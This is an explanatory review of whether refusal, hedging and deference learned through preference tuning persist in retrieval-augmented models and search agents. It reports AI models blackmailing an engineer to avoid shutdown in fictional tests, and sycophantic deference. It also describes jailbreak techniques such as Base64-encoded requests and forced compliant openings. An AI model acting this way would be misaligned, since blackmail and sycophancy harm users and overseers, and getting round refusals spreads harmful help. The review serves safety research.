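# Whether refusal, hedging and deference learned from chat preferences persist when language models read retrieved documents

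## Preference tuning, retrieval, and what it means for a behaviour to persist

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At that stage, the model will continue almost any passage in almost any voice. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a narrower range of behaviour. It answers questions, refuses some requests, hedges some answers, and defers to some people and sources. Much of this behaviour comes from preference tuning, which means training a model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. Tendencies like these are called dispositions when they are stable across prompts, and researchers measure them by how often the behaviour occurs.

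The judgments mostly concern answers to chat prompts. In use, though, the prompt (everything the model reads before it answers) often contains a lot of other people's writing. A help desk or legal research tool fetches documents that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Whether behaviours learned from chat persist in this setting has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "persist" means.

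### From demonstrations to preference pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the training method that later work varies. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of a further set of prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a single score to an answer, given its prompt. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its answers scored higher. Any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the rankings were noisy.

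A ranking breaks down into pairs. For a prompt *x*, let *y_w* be the preferred or "chosen" answer and *y_l* the "rejected" one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, turns the two rewards into a probability that a judge prefers *y_w*:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the gaps make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The chat model, written π_θ, then maximises

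$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where π_ref is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the chat model would drift towards text on which the reward model's numbers mean little.

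It turns out that the separate reward model can go. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above, in which the best model multiplies each old probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward rescaling term *Z* depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss on the chat model itself, the DPO loss:

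$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each prompt, the loss compares how much the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have changed since tuning began, and it falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. At a common setting, β = 0.1, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's moves the implied preference only from 0.50 to about 0.53, so training keeps moving the probabilities in these directions for a long while.

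*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the reward-model route and DPO as members of one family, which is accurate enough for this section's purposes. Both training objectives are averages over *D*, the prompts in the training set. They do not determine how the model will respond to prompts unlike those in *D*, and few prompts in *D* contain retrieved documents.

### What a pair can teach

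Refusal, declining a request because it is harmful or improper, is the plainest case. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's open models, describes preference pairs for two kinds of prompt. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The developers obtained the unsafe answers partly with jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get past a model's training. For a harmless prompt, the rejected answer is an over-refusal, which declines the request needlessly. Without the harmless prompts, nothing in the data would discourage the model from refusing everything. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers considered refusals from a human-written collection but chose to have the model write its own under a special instruction.

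Models now also do much of the judging. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

Preference data has pushed models both towards and away from hedging, which means saying that an answer is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. In contrast, the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined was slightly biased against hedging. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small but statistically significant gap. The bias is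 stronger in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy at picking the right answer dropped by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

Models can learn deference from chat preferences without anyone noticing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Such agreement becomes sycophancy when a model adopts a user's view beyond what the evidence warrants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker preference for agreement. In three datasets,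 the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected answer more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

Yet a model can learn sycophancy from preference pairs that contain none. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data, gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after, though they found no pair in which a model did this. In about half of the data, a large model had written every chosen answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels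 were swapped. DPO had passed on the difference in sycophancy between the two models. A disposition learned this way has no stated rule, and so no stated conditions on when it applies, which means that testing is needed to find out whether it persists when the prompt contains documents.

### How documents reach the prompt

Retrieval starts with a corpus cut into pieces. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network turned each chunk into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The system ranked the chunks by how closely their lists matched the question's, then gave the top few to a language model along with the question.

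Lewis and colleagues trained the question network and the language model together. Most of the experiments on refusal and hedging use something plainer: an ordinary chat model with an off-the-shelf search engine in front of it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set out such a pipeline in full. The user's question *q* goes to BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. BM25 ranks some 20 million passages from Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long, and the system keeps the top *k*, here five. A template then assembles the prompt: an instruction, the documents *D_k*, and last the question. With *G* for the model and *r* now for its response,

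$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q) \qquad \text{beside} \qquad r = G(i' \oplus q)$$

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end, and *i* and *i′* are the instructions with and without documents. At least 5,000 characters of Wikipedia now stand before a question that may be ten words long. A search agent, a model that decides for itself when to search, what to search for and what to read, can go round this loop many times.

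The two formulas also separate two sources of knowledge: parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without documents, and contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies. In practice, a model given documents can still use its parametric knowledge. When no retrieved document contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. An and colleagues gave chat models five random passages and told them to use only those. Phi-3-Medium, a Microsoft model, still got 28.8% of the questions right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1.9%. A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge disagree.

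### Persistence as a matched comparison

A behaviour *b* persists, over a set of questions, to the extent that it is as frequent with documents as without:

$$\Delta_b = P(b \mid q, D) - P(b \mid q)$$

A value of zero means the rate has not changed, and a negative value means the behaviour has become rarer. The comparison is matched, meaning that both sides use the same questions. Otherwise, a change in the rate might only mean that one set of questions was harder or more dangerous than the other.

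Suppose a model answers 100 questions on railway history, first alone and then with one retrieved passage per question. Half of the passages come from a reliable source and state the answer. The other half are on the right topic but do not contain the answer.

| Retrieved passage | Questions | Hedged, no documents | Hedged, with documents | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 50 | 30 | 5 | −0.50 |
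| Does not contain the answer | 50 | 30 | 20 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 25 | −0.35 |

Most of the overall change of −0.35 is appropriate, because a model that has just read the answer in a good source should stop hedging. Only the ten hedges that the model dropped when the passage did not settle the question count as a loss of the disposition. An overall Δ can also hide such losses. If the model dropped ten hedges it should have kept and added ten it did not need, Δ would be zero.

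So we also have to judge whether the documents warranted a raw difference, and the standard varies with the behaviour. Hedging should depend on the evidence, which documents routinely change, while refusal should depend on the harm in the request, which they change less often. An and colleagues give an example where documents may matter to refusal. If the corpus consists of statutes, answering a legal question may no longer count as practising law without a licence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include this kind of judgment in their measure of agreement. Their grader first assesses whether the user's claim is sound, and counts agreement as a failure only if the claim needed correcting.

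### What else changes along with the documents

The instruction to the model usually changes when documents are added, and that change could shift behaviour by itself. An and colleagues told their models to use only their own knowledge in one condition and to "only use the following documents" in another. They kept the wordings as close as they could, and added a condition that allowed both sources. Unsafe answers were about as common under either document instruction, which suggests that the exact wording mattered little for refusal. This is weaker evidence about hedging, because telling a model to use only the documents implies that it should report the doubts expressed in them rather than its own.

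Adding documents also lengthens the prompt, which can affect the model's competence. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, seemed to keep its refusals when documents were added. An and colleagues then tested it on harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. It answered 42.5% correctly, compared with at least 63.6% for each of the ten other models, and declined 22.2%, often because it wrongly judged that the documents contained nothing relevant. Its apparent caution was therefore a result of poor reading. Harmless, answerable questions help detect this problem, and filler text helps test whether length alone changes behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, while long, generic analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone did not cause the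 increase.

Few experimenters read thousands of answers themselves, so they use another model as a judge to label them. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, whose labels matched a second judge's on 85% of answers. Errors that are equally common with and without documents mostly make a difference harder to see, but errors that depend on the documents can create a difference that isn't real. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless chat answers but 7% of harmless answers that quote a source, a model that had not changed at all would show a rise of five percentage points. This is a practical concern because An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 often raised false alarms when they used it on the documents themselves, and they had to add a second judge for that task.

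### Refusal and abstention

A model may decline because a request is harmful, which is refusal, or because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, which is abstention. Researchers often use one word for both. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and include harm among the grounds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses "over-refusal" for needless admissions of ignorance, and the "refusal rate" that An and colleagues report for Gemma-7B is strictly an abstention rate. A retrieved passage that supplies a missing fact gives a model good reason to stop abstaining, but it seldom makes a harmful request harmless. A reported fall in "refusal" may therefore mean that a model has found the answer, or that it has stopped declining harmful requests.

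Safety refusals and abstentions for lack of knowledge are related inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For instance, a request for a phone number is unanswerable if the person is fictional and improper if the person is real and private. In six models, both behaviours shifted the internal activations in similar directions. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions was only 58 to 63% accurate on refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Retrieved text that weakens one behaviour may well weaken the other, but each needs to be measured separately.

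## Three views of what happens to trained behaviour

There are three main explanations of what happens to a learned behaviour when the prompt includes documents. On the chat-bound view, preference tuning taught the behaviour for direct questions and did not cover answering from sources, which is a different task. On the reweighting view, tuning adjusted mechanisms the model already had, so the behaviour persists in other settings, though perhaps at a different strength. On the updating view, which is about deference, a model that defers to its user is treating the user's claim like any other text in the prompt, so a document can have the same effect.

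Researchers don't divide neatly into camps over this. For example, An and colleagues argue for the chat-bound view, but one of their findings is among the better evidence for reweighting.

### Behaviour that belongs to chat

An older form of the chat-bound view comes from research on jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave mismatched generalisation as one reason users could get GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to answer requests the models were trained to refuse. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some prompts that its safety training did not prepare it for, and it follows the instructions instead of refusing. For example, Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but complied when the question was written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits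 and symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but safety training probably contains no requests written in it.

Base64 is an extreme case, but Wei and colleagues also listed milder ones, such as asking for the answer in an unusual format or writing many unrelated requests in a row. They expected the mismatch to get worse, if anything, in larger models, because these can handle more kinds of prompt and safety training would have to cover those too.

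Applied to retrieval, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety training consists almost entirely of requests that a user puts directly to the model.
2. A model with documents in its prompt has a different task, which is to find, select and combine what the sources contain.
3. The ability to do that task comes from pretraining and general instruction-following, so the model has it whether or not safety training covered it.
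4. A disposition learned on one task does not, by default, extend to another.

A model with documents will therefore answer some requests that it would otherwise decline, even if the documents are harmless. An and colleagues similarly describe combining information from sources as "an instruction that does not match the safety training". They also suspect that relevant documents lead the model to treat a topic as unproblematic, and that once it has started to answer, it draws on its own knowledge to be as helpful as possible.

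Anthropic has confirmed that its safety training for Claude once matched premise 1. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the harmlessness training took place in chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in fictional tests where the models could act on their own, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. If they are right, the chat-bound view also predicts that the habits of the base model (the model as it was after pretraining) will replace a lost behaviour.

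Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to short descriptions of a dilemma are poor evidence of how it would behave as an agent, which can use tools and take actions. A typical safety test describes the dilemma in a few lines: a company will retire the model tomorrow, and the model could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to piece this together from a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. They argue that the two cases differ in their inputs, the possible actions, the interactions with the environment and the model's internal processing. They see the same gap in alignment training, but concede that whether behaviour generalises from short descriptions to agent settings is still an open empirical question.

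*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides some experimental support for premise 4. The researchers trained models to imitate either a safe teacher or one that carried out tasks without regard to safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The researchers propose that this happens because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, so a model can learn to do a new task without learning to do it safely.

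However, premise 4 is the weakest of the four. Developers have reported that safety training in one language carries over to others, though Wei and colleagues mention this claim with caution about how far it goes. Retrieved passages are also ordinary prose, much closer to a chat than Base64 is, so the chat-bound view has to rest on the change of task rather than on the text itself.

Some of the explanations grouped under this view do not really involve a failure to generalise. Wei and colleagues' second explanation, competing objectives, is that a prompt can set the training to follow instructions against the training to refuse. If a user tells the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's", obeying makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that models refused less once they could search, and they offer two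 hypotheses, one involving a failure to generalise and one involving competing objectives. In the first, "task framing shift", retrieved content moves the model from judging whether a request is safe to synthesising information. In the second, "instructional interference", the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer outweigh its instructions about safety.

If interference is the cause, the tendency to refuse carries over to the new setting but is overridden there, which is closer to the reweighting view. Keeping the documents but removing the instruction to answer from them could distinguish the two hypotheses. Refusal rates should then recover if the instruction lowered them, and stay low if the documents did.

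### Behaviour that persists at a different strength

On the reweighting view, preference tuning changes how often a model refuses, hedges or agrees. The base model can already do all three because its training text contains many examples of each. The mathematics of preference tuning also suggests this view. In the solution behind DPO, the best model only reweights answers that the old model could already give, so an answer that was impossible before tuning stays impossible. But this solution describes the ideal result for a given prompt. It doesn't show what happens inside the network, or how far a change made on chat prompts extends to other prompts.

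In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions internally handle knowledge conflicts, where the prompt and the model's memory supply different answers. Earlier research had traced such conflicts to a small number of attention heads, units that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads favour the answer in the prompt, others favour the answer in memory, and many influential heads do both. If tuning rewires the model, a largely new set of heads should settle the conflict afterwards, whereas if it gates the model, the same heads should do so with different strength. Pandere and colleagues found gating in all three model families they tested.

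The argument for persistence is that the mechanisms behind these behaviours predate chat training and are not specific to chat. On this view, tuning sets how strongly the mechanisms operate. Adding documents may strengthen or weaken them, but it leaves them in place, along with the differences tuning created between models. A model that is more cautious than its rivals in chat should therefore remain so with documents. One finding from An and colleagues fits this view. Their safety ranking of eleven models stayed mostly the same when they added documents, except for Gemma-7B, which had poor reading comprehension. They concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it.

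Son and colleagues show how such an adjustment might work for refusal. They took two internal directions, one associated with safety refusals and the other with abstentions, and added each to the activations of models reading prompts they would normally answer. This generally made the models decline more often, though the effect was strong in the Llama models and only slight in the Gemma models. The models also gave different reasons for declining depending on which direction was added. If documents affect these directions unequally, a model could lose much of its caution about harm while keeping most of its caution about answering when it doesn't know, or the reverse.

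This view allows trained behaviour to change in strength by any amount, so it would risk predicting nothing if it did not also claim that models keep their order. That claim is a modest form of persistence. Suppose three models give unsafe answers to 1%, 2% and 4% of harmful questions without documents, and to 10%, 20% and 40% with them. The order is the same, but each model gives unsafe answers ten times as often. The chat results would still be useful for choosing between the models, but anyone relying on the 1% figure would be badly misled.

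Inferring behaviour from internal mechanisms is also open to doubt. Pandere and colleagues studied factual conflicts, not refusal, in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so applying their findings to refusal is an extrapolation. Even if the refusal mechanism survives, it may not engage. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that it engaged on some hazardous questions in open-ended form, but barely at all on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. If a model has the mechanism but it never engages, the model's behaviour will match what we would expect if the chat-bound view were correct.

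### Deference as a case of updating

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people rated agreeable answers highly, so models learned to seek approval. Deference to users would then be a social habit, and there would be no particular reason to expect models to defer to an encyclopaedia. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead treat sycophancy as part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer in light of information in the prompt. This process is mostly useful, since retrieval would be pointless without it. On their account, factual sycophancy occurs when the process gives a bare assertion too much weight, so that the model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user seems to believe it.

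They base their argument on three observations that a single process would explain. Models also adopt false claims from sources other than the user, and do so more readily when the source appears reliable. A user's claim influences a model about as much even when the model is told that the user will never see the answer, which is hard to explain if the aim is approval. Disabling a small set of weights that support sycophancy also makes a model less responsive to reliable sources.

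Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much weight a claim deserves. For two possible answers, *A* and *B*, and a source's statement *s*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident in *A*, or odds of 9 to 1, and a reference work that is right 95% of the time on such questions supports *B*. The last fraction is 5/95, so the odds become 9 to 19 and confidence in *A* should drop to about 32%. If the statement comes from a user who is only guessing, the fraction is 1 and confidence should stay at 90%. A model that drops to 32% in both cases is updating correctly on the reference work but sycophantically on the user's guess. Shapira and colleagues use the rule as an ideal and do not assume that models follow it. They also judge an update by the support available at the time, so a model that accepts an error from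 a normally reliable source has still updated correctly.

Preference tuning can still affect sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. The updating view can explain this if tuning increased the weight the model gives to claims in its prompt. In that case, the same training should also have made OLMo 3 more likely to accept claims in documents. A finding that it affected only deference to users would count against the updating view.

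This view is narrower than the other two. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise of a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views, and they do not discuss refusing harmful requests. The view could be extended to refusal by supposing that documents matter only if they contain evidence about whether the request is acceptable, but Shapira and colleagues do not make this extension.

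### Where the views part

All three views are consistent with a drop in refusals or hedges, so deciding between them requires knowing what the drop depends on. If harmless, irrelevant documents reduce refusals as much as relevant ones do, the change of task is more likely to be the cause than anything in the documents. If models change places in the safety ranking when given documents, and poor reading does not explain the change, that is evidence against the reweighting view. The updating view depends on whether deference to sources and deference to users rise and fall together, both across models and when someone tries to reduce one of them.

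The views also differ over whether developers can fix a problem using only chat data, and the evidence is mixed. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), four models that had already gone through safety training still behaved unsafely in 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, as the chat-bound view would predict. Safety training in the tool setting improved safety, and most of the improvement lasted through later training for helpfulness.

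However, Kutasov and colleagues greatly improved results in their tests of autonomous behaviour by training on a small set of chats without tools. In these chats, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Most of the benefit disappeared when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. So chat training can change behaviour well outside chat, at least when the answers explain why one course of action is better than another. That counts against the strictest form of the chat-bound view, although the tests involved blackmail and sabotage, which are quite different from refusing a harmful question that comes with five paragraphs of Wikipedia.

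The table sets out what each view predicts in its plainest form.

| | Chat-bound | Reweighting | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal beside harmless documents | Falls towards the rate of a model without safety training, even if the documents are irrelevant | May change a lot, but the models that refuse most without documents still refuse most | No direct prediction; by extension, little change, because the documents give no evidence that the request is acceptable |
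| Hedging | Fades whether or not the documents settle the question | Changes in strength, perhaps by a different amount from refusal, and models keep their order | Falls when a document appears to settle the question, and otherwise stays |
| A false claim from a source | Resistance learned in chat disappears, and the model is about as credulous as its base model | The tuned model resists more or less than its base model, using the same machinery | The model adopts the claim more often the more reliable the source seems, and models that yield more to users also yield more to sources |
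| A fix trained only on chat | Works in chat and fails with documents | Carries over, though perhaps at reduced strength | A fix for sycophancy carries over, but also makes the model slower to accept correct information from documents |

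## Whether harmless documents weaken refusal

In the most direct test, An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven chat models, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. The questions came from nine existing collections and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware and fraud to political campaigning and unlicensed legal advice. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers treat every question as one that a model should decline with or without documents, so they count any rise in unsafe answers as weaker refusal.

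### Eleven models and five paragraphs of Wikipedia

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues also checked the paragraphs, using two judge models and then reading the flagged ones themselves. In 5.3% of cases at least one of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Its last column averages the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of document appeared.

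| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
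| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

In chat, the two small Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions. With documents, the rate rose to about 9% for the Llama models but only to 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking was more stable across all eleven models, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between safety in chat and safety with documents (1 would mean an identical order), or 0.90 excluding Gemma-7B. This fits the reweighting view, though chat scores would have been little help to a developer choosing among the safest few models.

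There is mixed support for the simplest version of the chat-bound view, on which refusal falls towards the rate of a model without safety training. Zephyr is a Mistral model without the usual safety training, and documents hardly changed its rate of almost 39%. With documents, Mistral-V0.3 came close to that rate. None of the Llama models did, but they are built differently, so Zephyr is only a rough guide to how they would behave without safety training.

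Could the few harmful paragraphs be responsible for the rise? For Llama-3-8B the two kinds of document combine as follows:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% \;+\; 0.053 \times 31.5\% \;\approx\; 7.5\% + 1.7\% \;\approx\; 9.2\%$$

So about 82% of its unsafe answers followed harmless documents. A cruder calculation leads to the same conclusion. If harmless documents had no effect, the overall rate of unsafe answers could rise by at most 5.3 percentage points, even if the model answered every question that came with a harmful paragraph. But Llama-3-8B's rate rose by 8.9 points and GPT-4o's by 9.2.

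The rise from 7.9% to 31.5% is harder to interpret because the two rates come from different questions. The harmful paragraphs mostly concerned malware, a topic on which Llama-3-8B was already less safe than usual in chat. The comparison between 0.3% and 7.9% does not have this problem, because even if every unsafe chat answer had been to a question with harmless documents, the chat rate for those questions would be only 0.32%.

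In chat, Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers fell into seven of the 16 risk categories, and with documents they spread to all of them, including political campaigning and adult content. Some of these categories cover breaches of a usage policy more than dangers to anyone, so a rate of 9.2% does not mean that the model gave dangerous help 9.2% of the time.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents and found two kinds of behaviour. In some answers, the model used the documents for a purpose their writers had not intended. For example, one model was given a document that explained why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other answers, the model added harmful material from its training, although its instructions limited it to the documents. The second kind shows the loss of refusal more clearly,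 because the model already had the information and refused to give it in chat.

Even a single paragraph changed the models' behaviour noticeably, and further paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely. Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it often failed to find the answers to harmless questions in the paragraphs. Its rate of unsafe answers still rose to 15.9% when the documents did contain a harmful answer.

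The judge is another possible source of error. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five safety judges, including Llama Guard 2, assessed the same answers with and without harmless retrieved documents. The documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average, and in a hand-checked sample 64% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. An and colleagues avoided this problem because their judge saw only the question and the answer. Their judge could still have misjudged answers written from documents, which may read differently from chat answers. To explain Llama-3-8B's rise, it would have to wrongly flag about 9% of the model's answers with documents and almost none without. Claude's rate of 1% with the same documents makes this unlikely. It is still possible, because a model that declines more often leaves the judge fewer answers to misjudge.

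### Agents that search for themselves

Yu and colleagues used four small open models and GPT-4o-mini to build agents that ran their own searches and could choose not to search. One agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the web. They counted refusals on four sets of requests. Two sets test for social bias, one adapted from BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, and the other taken from AIR-Bench. The other two contain harmful requests, with 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 tasks from SafeArena, a benchmark for web agents. For comparison, they included "uncensored" copies of the open models, which other developers had made by removing an internal direction associated with refusal.

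Refusal rates fell in all 60 combinations of model, agent and test set, by an average of 22 percentage points. The table shows refusal rates, in per cent, for the open models on two of the test sets. The web agent in the table is the one Yu and colleagues built with Autogen, a software framework for agents.

| Test set and model | Chat | Uncensored, chat | Wikipedia agent | Wikipedia agent, safety prompt | Web agent | Web agent, safety prompt |
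|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeArena, Qwen | 90 | 10 | 62 | 68 | 72 | 82 |
| SafeArena, LLaMA | 82 | 58 | 65 | 75 | 61 | 82 |
| SafeArena, Gemma | 88 | 24 | 63 | 79 | 57 | 78 |
| SafeArena, Mistral | 86 | 46 | 57 | 70 | 47 | 67 |
| BBQ, Qwen | 90 | 13 | 79 | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| BBQ, LLaMA | 80 | 74 | 50 | 78 | 45 | 77 |
| BBQ, Gemma | 96 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 46 | 82 |
| BBQ, Mistral | 95 | 93 | 84 | 88 | 83 | 90 |

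The paper, which also appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, makes the stronger claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without search. The refusal rates only partly support this. The four open models and three agents allow 48 comparisons between an agent and an uncensored copy of its model. The agent refused less often in 14 of them, all on the bias tests. On the two sets of harmful requests, no agent refused less often than the uncensored copy, and Qwen's agents refused several times as often as the uncensored Qwen. Two results from a separate experiment with a different search method do support the claim. LLaMA's agent refused 36% of SafeArena tasks and 68% of XSTest prompts, compared with 54% and 78% for its uncensored copy.

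A fall in refusals is also easiest to justify on the bias tests. Yu and colleagues shortened the BBQ questions so that an agent could search for them, which produced questions like "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" A model that has just read employment statistics has good grounds for answering that. The uncensored copies are an odd standard here too, since the uncensored Mistral still declined 93% of the questions. But not all of the extra answers simply reported statistics. On a five-point scale where higher means less biased, Gemma's Wikipedia agent dropped from 4.83 to 2.22, though the scale gives its lowest mark to a stereotype that goes without comment, and a bare statistic could count as one.

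Fewer refusals of harmful requests did not always make the answers much more harmful. LLaMA's Wikipedia agent refused 86% of the XSTest prompts, down from 98%, but the average safety score of its answers fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. A model can respond to a harmful request with a harmless answer, for instance by explaining how to protect oneself against the crime.

Yu and colleagues also tried safety prompts. One told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a search query, and to explain itself if it could not go ahead. Another told it to check its answer afterwards for accuracy and ethical problems. Over the 60 combinations, the prompts reduced the average loss of refusals from 22 points to 12, so Yu and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that such measures fail. LLaMA's web agent returned to its chat refusal rate on SafeArena, and Qwen's Wikipedia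 agent did so on BBQ. In nine combinations, however, refusals fell further. GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent, for example, went from 85% to 76% on XSTest. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. A developer could not rely on the prompts without testing them on the particular agent.

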